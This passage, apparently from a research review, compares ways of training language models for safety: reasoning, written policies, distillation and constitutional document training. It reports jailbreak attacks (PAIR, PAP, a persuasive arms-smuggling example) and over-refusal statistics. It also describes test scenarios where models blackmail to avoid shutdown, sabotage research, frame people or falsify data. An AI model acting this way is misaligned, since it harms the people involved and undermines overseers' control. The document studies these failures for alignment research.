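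If practice at reasoning does some harm, comparing safety reasoning with direct answers could understate the value of the safety content, because the benefit has to offset that harm before it shows. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that unguided reasoning helped far less than reasoning that checked the request for harm. But the harm may be smaller in a typical safety experiment, because the mathematics training was much heavier than most safety training. It used eight passes over 20 times as many examples as STAR-1 has.

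### Rules and precedents

Jin and colleagues compared detailed rules with example cases, which they likened to statutes and precedents in law. They used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which doesn't normally reason before answering, and Deepthought-8B, which does.

The policy covers 12 categories of harm, from violent crime to election misinformation. It requires the model to refuse harmful requests in one sentence, but allows paraphrasing, classification, educational discussion and historical description. For each training request, the model received the policy for the relevant category and wrote an analysis and an answer. No stronger model wrote the examples, but GPT-4o scored them, and only those with full marks for both reasoning and answer stayed in the dataset.

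This filter kept only 603 of LLaMA's 5,509 outputs (11%) and 1,489 of Deepthought's 3,509 (42%). Jin and colleagues then took up to 50 examples per category and resampled them to make a set of 500. LLaMA had only one usable example about weapons of mass destruction and four about suicide and self-harm, so its 500 examples include at most 257 different ones. Training made one pass through the 500 examples in batches of 64, which updated the model's weights only about eight times. That is very little training for a 12-part policy, so a poor result for detailed rules could mean that the model never learned them.

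The detailed-rules arm trained on these examples. The cases arm trained on reasoning and answers that the model wrote when its prompt included some relevant cases and a brief rule to reflect on social norms and applicable law. The direct-refusal arm trained on requests that were all paired with the same apology.

Jin and colleagues tested these arms and the untrained models on StrongREJECT, using two attacks, PAIR and PAP. PAP rewrites a request to make it more persuasive, in this case by misrepresenting the situation. In one example, an "aspiring geopolitical analyst" asks how to move rifles from Moldova to the Donbas region. The table shows ASR in percent.

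| Arm | LLaMA, PAIR | LLaMA, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Direct refusal | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Cases did better than detailed rules in every column. Two of the gaps, 7.5 points for LLaMA under PAIR and 8.7 for Deepthought under PAP, are about two standard errors. The other two are small enough to be due to chance. So the results are moderate evidence that the long policy was no better than the short one, and weaker evidence that it was worse.

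The arms also differ in more than the policy. Jin and colleagues describe a GPT-4o filter for the detailed-rules examples but not for the cases, and found that some of the case examples contained no real reasoning. For instance, the "analysis" of a request about where to hide a camera to spy on a roommate was just a refusal. Such examples are close to direct refusals, which worked very well against these attacks, so they could explain part of the cases' advantage.

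In all four comparisons, training a model to refuse directly with a single repeated apology made it more resistant to jailbreaks than training it to reason about a policy's detailed rules. The gap was only one point for LLaMA under PAIR, effectively a tie, but 28 and 34 points for Deepthought.

### What direct refusal cost

Jin and colleagues nevertheless prefer reasoning, because direct refusal made the models much less helpful on the safe requests in XSTest. Detailed rules also reduced helpfulness more than cases did. After training on cases, LLaMA answered 85.2% of the safe requests, down from 88.0%, and Deepthought answered 86.6%, down from 88.8%. Each model therefore refused only about six or seven more of the 250 requests.

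They conclude that direct refusal restricts what a model can do and leads to indiscriminate refusal. But every request in the training data was hazardous, and every refusal was identical. Experiments by In and colleagues and by Kim and Kim suggest that both features increase over-refusal, so a fairer test of direct refusal would use varied refusals and include some harmless requests.

The reasoning arms had no harmless examples either, and the cases arm lost little helpfulness. Reasoning about why a request is harmful may stop refusals from spreading to other requests. Or the reasoning arms may have changed the models less. Under PAIR, Deepthought's ASR fell by 4 or 5 points in the reasoning arms and by 33 with direct refusal, so the reasoning arms should also have smaller side effects. Stopping the direct-refusal training early, once helpfulness had fallen as much as it did in the reasoning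 arms, would show which arm was safer at the same level of helpfulness.

Adding harmless examples would probably have made the models less safe. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that made STAR-1, trained three Qwen3 models on STAR-1 with and without its accompanying harmless examples. The harmless examples reduced average over-refusal by about 4 points in each model, but also reduced the average safety rate by 4 to 7 points. A loss of that size would erase the small advantage that direct refusal had over detailed rules in LLaMA, but not the advantage it had in Deepthought.

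### A reward that ignores the policy

Jin and colleagues also used RL to train models to reason with brief rules and cases. They call this method CADA. Its reward for each harmful request was

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the model complies} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses without reasoning} \\ 1 & \text{if it refuses with reasoning} \end{cases}$$

along with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains. Jin and colleagues had considered using a judge to score it, but found that when a model reasoned and then refused, the reasoning was usually sound.

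CADA cut LLaMA's ASR to 20.4% under PAIR and 8.1% under PAP, the best results for that model. So the most successful LLaMA training used neither a detailed policy nor a judge with access to one. Although CADA trained only on harmful requests, the models also answered slightly more of the safe XSTest requests than before training, 89.1% for LLaMA and 91.2% for Deepthought. A lack of harmless examples therefore can't fully explain why direct refusal reduced helpfulness. The drift penalty may have prevented the same loss in CADA.

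The main comparison of CADA with other methods leaves out direct refusal, which would have been a strong competitor. On LLaMA, CADA beat direct refusal by 17 points under PAIR and roughly matched it under PAP. On Deepthought, direct refusal did much better than CADA, with an ASR of 51.4% against 76.2% under PAIR and 6.1% against 23.0% under PAP.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

In a separate test, Jin and colleagues put the safety text in the prompt without training any models. This time the detailed version covered all 12 categories, because a deployed model wouldn't know the category in advance. They also tested a larger model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The table again shows ASR in percent.

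| Model and attack | No safety text | Detailed rules | Brief rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | 19.4 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, PAIR | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, PAP | 39.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 48.7 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Detailed rules made both LLaMA models easier to jailbreak but made Deepthought harder to jailbreak. They also made all three models less helpful on safe requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that long rules make a model give too much weight to alarming words in harmless requests, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs. They suggest that long rules also make a model miss harmful requests that the rules don't list.

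For LLaMA-3-8B, though, most of the increase in ASR occurred even without detailed rules. Under PAIR, detailed rules raised its ASR by 34 points, and the brief rule with cases raised it by 28. Both prompts also told the model to write a full analysis before answering, which the LLaMA models don't normally do, and that instruction may have caused most of the increase. A prompt that asked for an analysis without mentioning safety would test this, but the experiment didn't include one.

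The content of the policy may have done some harm too. Its rules to assume that users have good intentions and to allow educational discussion are reasonable, but a jailbreak can exploit them. In one published example, LLaMA-3-8B immediately refused a request for the techniques of professional hitmen without the policy, but with it, the model decided that the request broke none of the listed rules and promised an "informative and educational" answer.

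Putting detailed rules in the prompt raised LLaMA-3-8B's ASR under PAIR to 78.3%, while training on reasoning written with such rules lowered it to 38.0%. The training used only the 11% of outputs that passed GPT-4o's filter, so the model learned from its successes in applying the policy rather than from its typical attempts. This selection may account for some of the benefit of training on policy-based reasoning.

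### Removing the rules about being helpful

The cleanest evidence that policy content matters comes from an ablation that removes only part of the policy. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models in repeated rounds. In each round, each model reasoned about requests with written rules in its prompt, sometimes starting from a flawed line of thought that it had to correct. A safety classifier then selected good outputs for SFT, and the trained model wrote the examples for the next round.

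The prompt contained five safety rules modelled on OpenAI's specifications and some general rules to make the model also consider helpfulness. Wu and colleagues repeated the training without the general rules. The safety score is the average percentage of safe answers across six jailbreak benchmarks.

| Model | Rules | Jailbreak safety | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Safety and general | 93.6 | 11.6 |
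| | Safety only | 92.9 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Safety and general | 94.2 | 14.1 |
| | Safety only | 94.1 | 18.7 |

Removing the general rules raised over-refusal by more than 4 points in both models and hardly affected safety. The safety effect on Qwen3-14B is slightly uncertain because the paper's scores for the six benchmarks average 95.8, not the 94.2 given in the ablation. Both versions reasoned and trained on the same kinds of requests, including 1,000 ordinary ones, so the written rules did add something. But changing the rules also changed the final answers and which examples passed the filter, so the effect may not have come through the reasoning.

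Wu and colleagues didn't run the opposite ablation, which would keep the general rules and remove the safety rules. That ablation would show whether a model needs a written rule against helping with crimes or has already learned this well enough.

They did find that which model generates the reasoning can matter more than this change in the rules. With the same rules in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B reached a jailbreak safety score of 81.1 after ordinary SFT on its own reasoning and 92.9 after SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model. For Qwen3-14B, the corresponding scores were 87.4 and 91.5.

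### Letting the model look up the rules

A model could also consult a policy only when it needs to. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced Adaptive Safe Context Learning (ASCL), a framework that gives Qwen3 models a tool for searching a safety document with 107 entries in 21 categories. The model decides whether a request calls for a search, reads any rules it retrieves, and continues reasoning.

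Results from the untrained models indicate how much the rules add to a simple warning. Each cell in this table gives average safety rate (higher is better), followed by average over-refusal (lower is better).

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 65.7 / 6.0 | 68.9 / 5.1 | 73.8 / 5.9 |
| Brief reminder | 77.9 / 12.5 | 84.2 / 12.7 | 88.7 / 14.4 |
| Search tool, untrained | 92.8 / 23.4 | 96.6 / 22.7 | 97.7 / 28.4 |
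| Search tool, after SFT | 96.0 / 16.3 | 97.2 / 15.0 | 97.6 / 17.0 |
| Search tool, after SFT and RL | 98.9 / 6.0 | 99.0 / 4.3 | 98.6 / 5.8 |

The brief reminder was an instruction not to answer questions that violate regulations, with no specific rules. It produced roughly half of the safety gain that the search tool gave the untrained models. Access to the rules provided the rest but roughly doubled over-refusal compared with the reminder. In a study that compares a full policy only with no safety text, the policy's measured effect would include the effect of a general warning.

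Training removed most of the over-refusal. Wang and colleagues argue that selective consultation makes this possible, because a model that memorises rules learns to match words to categories. For example, they asked two models, "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" The model trained on STAR-1 and its harmless examples considered a policy on harassment and discrimination, then refused. The ASCL model retrieved the rules, identified the question as being about checkers, and gave advice.

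The large improvement in the last row could also have other causes. Most of the SFT examples involved sensitive but harmless requests from OR-Bench, and the biggest fall in over-refusal was on a harder set from the same benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, over-refusal fell from 43.8% to 5.2% on that set during RL, and from 12.4% to 5.6% on XSTest. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, also provided both the RL reward and the final scores.

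An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of the search tool. Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite the SFT examples, replacing phrases about retrieving the policy with phrases such as "According to my safety guidelines". Models trained on these examples learned to reason from remembered rules, and then had similar RL. Their general reasoning scores were the lowest of the four methods compared, which suggests that keeping the rules outside the model protects its other abilities, a separate benefit from resisting jailbreaks. The two arms didn't match exactly, because the rewritten dataset also used a fresh sample of requests.

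### When the model stops looking

During RL, the models tended to consult the rules more and more. Wang and colleagues counteracted this by giving extra weight to whichever choice was rarer among a group of responses to the same request. Before clipping extreme values, the weight of response $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{(|G|/N_i)^{0.5}}{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j}(|G|/N_j)^{0.5}}$$

where $|G|$ is the number of responses in the group and $N_i$ is the number that made the same choice as response $i$. If six of eight responses consult the rules, each of those has a weight of about 0.85, and the two that don't consult them have a weight of about 1.46. A good answer written without the rules therefore has more influence on training than an equally good one written with them.

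They also tried a simpler approach with Qwen3-4B, subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever the model consulted the policy for a sensitive but harmless request. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped consulting it for such requests altogether. Compared with standard RL, over-refusal rose only from 4.4% to 5.5%, and the safety rate fell from 99.1% to 98.7%. By this stage, reading the policy made almost no difference to whether the model answered these requests, though the model may still have relied on what the policy had taught it during SFT. Its average general reasoning score fell from 76.5 to 74.5.

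### Which models benefit from a policy?

Rules in the prompt hurt the LLaMA models, but in Wu and colleagues' study they raised the average jailbreak safety score from 21.9 to 84.4 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and from 20.8 to 83.8 for Qwen3-14B. This may be because applying a policy takes reasoning ability, which the LLaMA models lack. If so, size alone doesn't provide that ability, because LLaMA-3-70B also became easier to jailbreak. GPT-4o's filter passed 11% of LLaMA-3-8B's outputs and 42% of Deepthought's, which also fits this explanation.

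Earlier safety training could explain the pattern equally well. The LLaMA models already refused most harmful requests immediately, so asking them to analyse a request first replaced a fairly reliable response with a judgement they sometimes got wrong. Deepthought and the 14-billion-parameter models had much weaker defences against jailbreaks, so they had more room to improve. Giving the same rules to a strong reasoning model that already resists these attacks would help decide between the two explanations.

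Reasoning ability also isn't enough for a model to benefit from *training* on a policy. Putting the detailed rules in Deepthought's prompt cut its ASR under PAIR by 28 points, but training it on reasoning about them cut ASR by only 4. The small dataset may explain the weaker result. The format may also contribute, because Deepthought already writes its own reasoning steps before answering, and the new examples put a separate safety analysis in its output. By the time it began that analysis, it might already have planned a harmful answer.

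The tests probably favour short policies. A model can learn the obvious rules elsewhere, for instance from documents that discuss them. Detailed rules, like the judge's policy in RL, should matter most when the right answer is hard to guess. Jin and colleagues describe an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website the instructor hosts for the class. A blanket ban on writing cyberattacks would rule this out, but a more careful policy could allow it. However, their benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses clearly harmful requests and answers clearly safe ones, and their policy requires nothing more elaborate than a one-sentence refusal. To find out what a long policy adds, researchers would need to train two reasoning models on the same requests, one with the full policy and one with a brief rule, and test them on requests where the two texts call for different answers.

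## Can a model absorb a policy without being trained to reason about it?

A developer can also teach a model the content of a policy without any examples of safety reasoning. Several experiments from 2026 do this in one of three ways. The simplest is context distillation using answers alone. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the answers, and a teacher model with the policy in its context scores every token. In document training, the student trains on articles, memos and stories about the policy before it is trained to hold conversations.

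All three can work, at least on some tests. It is harder to show that the policy's content is responsible, because few of the experiments compare the policy with some other text.

### A score for every token

In on-policy distillation, the teacher is often a copy of the student with the policy added to its prompt. The student sees only the request and writes an answer. The teacher then writes nothing, but calculates how likely it would have been to produce each of the student's tokens. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, define the signal for token $t$ as

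$$r_t = \log P_T(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $c$ is the policy, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Suppose the student opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time, and the teacher does so 3% of the time. The signal for "Sure" is $\ln(0.03/0.6) \approx -3.0$, so training makes that opening less likely. This method scores each token, whereas a judge in ordinary RL gives one score for the whole answer.

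Averaged over the student's own answers, the signal equals the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher. This form, called the reverse divergence, penalises the student for writing anything the teacher would not. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) explains that the student therefore concentrates on the teacher's most likely outputs and ignores the rarer ones. Askell and colleagues instead minimised the divergence from the teacher to the student, which penalises the student for assigning too little probability to anything the teacher might write.

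If the teacher is an exact copy of the student, the signal comes entirely from the policy text added to the teacher's prompt. But almost any added text would produce a signal, since a one-line warning or a long document about tax law would also shift the teacher's predictions. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), which studies teachers that see the solution to a problem, mentions controls that separate the effect of the information in the context from the effect of having any context. The safety experiments below don't report an equivalent control.

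### Fifty nonsense questions

*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) describes a March experiment by the research team at Baseten, which sells infrastructure for AI models. The team shortened and rewrote Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on requests about violence, crime and privacy violations.

The test used 50 nonsensical questions from BullshitBench, all unrelated to these subjects. One is how to reorganise code review for when developers accept 100% of an AI tool's code suggestions, on the reasoning that they accept 64% now and the figure rises by 8 points a quarter, so it will soon reach 100%. A good answer challenges the premise. To catch models that had learned to object to everything, Baseten rewrote the benchmark's other 50 questions so that they made sense.

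| Training | Who wrote the training answers | Feedback | Better at rejecting nonsense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | The student | Teacher with the constitution, for every token | Yes |
| Off-policy distillation | The teacher, with the constitution | The same, for every token | No |
| RL | The student | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one score per answer | No |
| SFT, on-policy | The student, after rounds of self-criticism | Imitation of every token | No |
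| SFT, off-policy | The student, revised using Claude Sonnet 4.6's criticism | Imitation of every token | No |

On-policy distillation helped the small model match Gemini 3 Pro on this test without making it less helpful on the sensible questions. Off-policy distillation used the same teacher and constitution but failed, which suggests that the student needs feedback on its own answers. RL also used the student's own answers, but one score per answer was apparently not enough.

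All five arms used the constitution, so the comparison tests how to deliver a policy, not whether the policy's content mattered. The argument for content is indirect. The constitution includes passages on honesty, and the model became better at admitting that a question makes no sense, even though the training requests were about other things. But the teacher was also prompted to answer in line with the constitution, which may have made it more critical of every request. Repeating the experiment without the honesty passages would help, because an equal improvement would show that those passages were not the cause.

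The experiment is also small, with only 50 questions, so two arms would have to differ by roughly 20 points for the gap to be clear. Baseten trained one model and doesn't report repeat runs. It acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the model acquired a principle.

### Distillation on ordinary safety tests

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from STAR-S, makes a broader comparison. The team had a strong language model read a safety policy and write requests that would violate it. They then kept the requests for which the policy changed the student's behaviour most, and trained three instruction-tuned models on them by on-policy distillation.

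Each cell in the table lists three percentages: the average ASR on four benchmarks, the share of safe XSTest requests answered, and the average score on three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 / 92.0 / 24.7 | 31.5 / 94.4 / 43.8 | 23.9 / 96.4 / 51.8 |
| None, with the policy in the prompt | 8.2 / 68.8 / 25.1 | 19.3 / 85.2 / 44.9 | 7.5 / 82.4 / 50.3 |
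| SFT on policy-based answers | 5.6 / 73.2 / 21.3 | 8.0 / 81.6 / 38.0 | 3.7 / 80.0 / 46.7 |
| RL with a policy-reading reward model | 5.6 / 79.4 / 24.8 | 7.5 / 82.0 / 43.6 | 3.5 / 86.2 / 51.0 |
| RL that encourages safety reasoning (AlphaAlign) | 6.1 / 82.4 / 23.4 | 8.0 / 84.0 / 41.1 | 3.7 / 86.8 / 49.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 4.7 / 90.0 / 24.8 | 7.0 / 88.8 / 44.6 | 3.0 / 90.4 / 52.1 |

Every kind of training greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR), and the methods ended within about 1.5 points of one another. They differed more in their side effects. On-policy distillation caused the least over-refusal and barely reduced general ability, while SFT on policy-based answers reduced general ability the most. AlphaAlign, which trains models to reason about safety, was no safer than distillation. A model of this size can evidently reach a low ASR on these tests without first learning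 to write safety reasoning.

SFT on answers worked here but failed in Baseten's experiment, probably because the tests here resemble the training requests much more closely. The comparison between SFT and on-policy distillation is confounded because the teacher changed along with the method. The SFT answers came from the strong model that invented the requests, whereas the distillation teacher was a version of the student.

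The students also became safer than the original models were with the policy in their prompts. Qwen2.5-7B had an ASR of 19.3% with the policy in its prompt, and 7.0% after distillation with no policy in the prompt. If the student had only imitated the original prompted model, its ASR should have stayed near 19%. The teacher improved during training because its weights slowly followed the student's, but it received no new policy text. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from the training process or the choice of requests. When Wu and colleagues selected requests at random, the same model's ASR on WildJailbreak was 25.9% instead of 12.4%, a far bigger difference than any between the training methods.

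### When the policy makes the teacher terse

Wen and colleagues found a serious problem with the simple version of on-policy distillation when they tested it on models that take images as well as text. They first distilled Qwen3-VL-4B from a copy of itself with a safety constitution in the prompt. The student became safer but much less helpful. Its answers became shorter and more alike, and it started refusing harmless questions. When asked whether an anarchist symbol could promote drug use, it said it couldn't help, then explained that the symbol has no connection with drugs.

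The student's answers shared very few words with the constitution, so it wasn't copying the text. The trouble came from the teacher, which itself gave short, cautious answers when the constitution was in its prompt. Training with the reverse divergence then concentrated the student on the most typical of these answers. Leaving the constitution out for 15% of the safety requests made little difference.

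Wen and colleagues therefore retrained the teacher before distilling from it. They used SFT on general and safety requests, all with a constitution in the prompt. For general requests, they used the model's own answers. For safety requests, stronger models wrote answers under the constitution, a judge picked the best, and the original model rewrote them in its own style.

The table shows Qwen3-VL-4B's results. The first two columns give win rates against the original model on BeaverTails-V, so 50 means no change. The last column gives compliance with safe requests on VLGuard.

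| Teacher | Safety | Helpfulness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 50.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Original model, with constitution | 64.5 | 25.0 | 96.6 |
| Retrained without constitution, and none in the prompt | 62.1 | 62.7 | 94.0 |
| Retrained with constitution, and constitution in the prompt | 77.8 | 81.3 | 94.8 |

Retraining the teacher mattered more for helpfulness than anything else, even though the constitution was present before and after the retraining. It had to be done in moderation, because five passes through the teacher's data instead of two cut the student's safety win rate from 77.8 to 55.7. Leaving out the model's own answers also lowered its score on a visual mathematics test from 72.7 to 64.6.

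Compliance rose slightly in the version that lost half its helpfulness. This is a reason for caution about PolicyAlign, whose tests measured compliance and correct answers and so probably would not have detected answers becoming short and unhelpful.

The last two rows come closest to comparing a model with and without a policy. The version with the constitution was 16 points safer in this model, 14 points safer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5 points safer in InternVL-3.5-8B. These figures could understate the effect of policy content, because the teacher without the constitution apparently trained on the same answers, many of which stronger models had written using the constitution. They could also overstate it, because the teacher saw a constitution during distillation only alongside safety-related requests, so its presence alone signalled that a request might be harmful. Using a constitution for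 the wrong category of harm would test for this.

The student may also learn reasoning from the answers. A teacher that can see a policy tends to prefer answers that give reasons, and a reason near the start of an answer can influence the rest of it, much as a chain of thought does. Requiring every answer to state its decision before its explanation would test this.

### Teaching a constitution through documents

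Document training resembles pretraining. A language model writes thousands of blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the policy, and a base model learns to predict their text before it is trained on conversations. Researchers often call the document stage midtraining because it falls between pretraining and the later stages.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude's constitution. One test is a fictional scenario in which the model handles a company's email, learns that it is about to be shut down, and discovers that the person responsible is having an affair. Many models respond with blackmail. Training on constitutional documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly mention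 such scenarios.

The format of the training data also mattered. Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with the document's information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the conversations, though their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas conversations may teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject.

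Google DeepMind found a similar division in Gemini 3 Flash, using a short list of desirable traits instead of a constitution. Training on documents was much more effective than SFT on conversations at teaching the model to name the traits. But SFT on answers written with the traits in the prompt (context distillation) improved behaviour more dependably, raising scores on all of the alignment tests, compared with most of them for documents.

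The drop from 65% to 19% can't be credited entirely to the constitution, because the comparison model skipped the whole document stage and so also missed hundreds of millions of tokens of text about AI behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, shows why the missing text matters. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training with no safety component.

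On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. On conversational tests, both document-trained models were at least as well aligned as the model trained without documents, and on blackmail both were substantially better. The model trained on good examples beat the one trained on bad examples on blackmail, so content had some effect there, but the two performed similarly on most of the other conversational tests. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

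Two extra control arms would help interpret the Anthropic result. One would train a model on documents about an unrelated policy, such as a building code, to measure the effect of extra documents alone. The other would use documents about a different AI constitution, with equally detailed rules on matters such as formatting, to measure what the subject of AI conduct adds. A gain could be clearly attributed to the values in Claude's constitution only if it exceeded the gains in both arms.

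### Descriptions, stories and worked examples

Kutasov and colleagues gave a model the constitution and had it write stories. These contain more than a policy, since many narrate the AI character's thoughts and feelings as it decides what to do. This narration is close to safety reasoning, except that it appears in a story instead of before an answer. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories is responsible, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

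Training on stories written without the constitution would test that idea. A second set of stories could keep each character's actions but cut the narrated thoughts, which would separate the effect of showing good conduct from the effect of showing good reasoning.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran controls of this kind in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter about the fair allocation of work, another describes clerks who always pick the cheapest crew, and a control set is unrelated to either. The researchers then trained the models on assignments where the cheapest crew was also the correct choice under the charter, and tested them on assignments where it was not.

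| Documents | GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew | Gemma 3 12B chose the charter's crew |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 37% | 22% |
| About the charter | 90% | 65% |
| About the charter, no worked examples | Not tested | 37% |
| About the cheapest crew | 5% | 12% |

Documents about the charter made a large difference compared with the same amount of unrelated text, so a model can absorb the content of a policy this way. Most of the effect depended on seeing the rules in use. About half of the charter documents included worked examples of clerks applying the charter, and when Baines and colleagues replaced these with further descriptions, the gain in Gemma fell from 43 points to 15. Even the remaining 15 points are uncertain, because Gemma's result with unrelated documents varied between 18% and 29% across runs with different amounts of text.

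Rules that the assignments never demonstrated were harder to teach. In another experiment, the training assignments plainly followed the charter but depended on only five of its seven rules. Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents had no worked examples of those two rules.

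### Reciting a policy and acting on it

A model can know a policy well and still not follow it. Google DeepMind's early document-trained models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers about values and blackmailed less often. These models had trained on different amounts of text, and more documents could improve memory and conduct separately, so comparing models trained on equal amounts would be more informative. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that they learned some of the constitution as facts about somebody else.

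The clearest separation between knowing a policy and following it comes from Baines and colleagues' invented world. They took the GLM-4.5-Air model that chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and repeated its fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 assignments changed to favour the cheapest crew. The new model chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time. A test of policy knowledge would have missed this change, because the new model did about as well as the old one in a quiz on the charter and recited the rules as readily. It was also about as likely to say that it preferred following rules to making money.

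Later RL can have a similar effect, depending on what it rewards. In Anthropic's experiment, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through RL, but the RL tasks were aimed at harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. In OpenAI's experiment, where RL rewarded only ability, the difference between good and bad documents mostly disappeared except on the questions closest to the documents. Baines and colleagues used RL on assignments that suited both motives. After this RL, a model trained on charter documents and answering without reasoning chose the charter's crew only 8 points more often than one trained on unrelated documents. With reasoning, a version of the model often considered the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

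## How much comes from the amount and quality of safety data?

Every method covered so far also gives the model new examples of good behaviour, which may produce most of the gain. If so, a large enough set of correct answers should work about as well as reasoning or a written policy. Quantity alone has done poorly in published experiments, where sets of a thousand examples have beaten sets many times larger. Quality matters a lot, but in most of these studies "quality" includes the reasoning, the policy, the teacher and the filter.

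### Ten thousand correct transcripts

The most informative experiments are in the same post as Anthropic's document training, but they train on conversations instead of documents. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. The unethical options were blackmailing someone, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model chose them 22% of the time on average.

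They then had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, collected responses, and used a judge to discard those in which the assistant misbehaved. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the misalignment rate only to 15%. Every transcript showed an AI behaving correctly in a situation much like the test, so a lack of relevant examples can't explain the weak result. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even worse.

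Next, they added instructions to the system prompt while generating responses to the same kind of scenario, then deleted the instructions before training. This is context distillation, and with the best instructions it worked much better.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, no added instructions | About 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, best added instructions | About 29 million | About 3% |
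| Honeypots, added instructions, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The judge could have let through more transcripts from some datasets than from others. Kutasov and colleagues therefore repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results. This rules out the number of transcripts as the explanation, but their length could still be one, since responses that discuss ethics may well be longer.

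Once the responses were good, tripling the dataset cut the rate from about 3% to 1%. There is no matching figure for 85 million tokens of the plain transcripts. If tripling the plain transcripts also cut the rate to a third, it would fall from 15% to 5%, which is still worse than the smaller set with added instructions.

### Reasons and rules in one instruction

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of admirable reasoning work better than examples of good behaviour alone. Their best instruction asks the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and admit uncertainty, but it also tells the model to be transparent, follow society's rules, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave the final decision to humans. These directions amount to a short policy, so the drop from 15% to 3% measures the combined effect of reasoning and policy content.

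They also tested the parts of this instruction separately, and none worked as well as the combination. These tests still don't cleanly separate the two causes, because a model that has just been given a rule against deception is likely to mention deception in its explanation.

"Reasoning" also has a narrower meaning here than in most experiments on safety reasoning. Extended thinking, Claude's separate chain of thought, was off in all these datasets, so the reasons appear in the visible response, where the model explains its choice. When the model acts as an agent, that explanation can still come before the action, so it may partly function as a chain of thought.

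Two published samples illustrate the difference. In one, written without added instructions, an AI that assesses damaged boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It argues at some length that the rival's methods will cause catastrophic failures, then rules out sabotage because doing so would compromise its integrity. In the other, written with the best instructions, an AI considers falsifying performance data. It lists its obligations, notes a warning in a compliance email, and plans to object through proper channels.

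Both AIs behave correctly, but the first spends much of its response giving reasons to misbehave. This resembles the hesitant reasoning that Zhang and colleagues found harmful in training data. The added instructions may have helped partly by removing such arguments, though one pair of samples from different scenarios is weak evidence.

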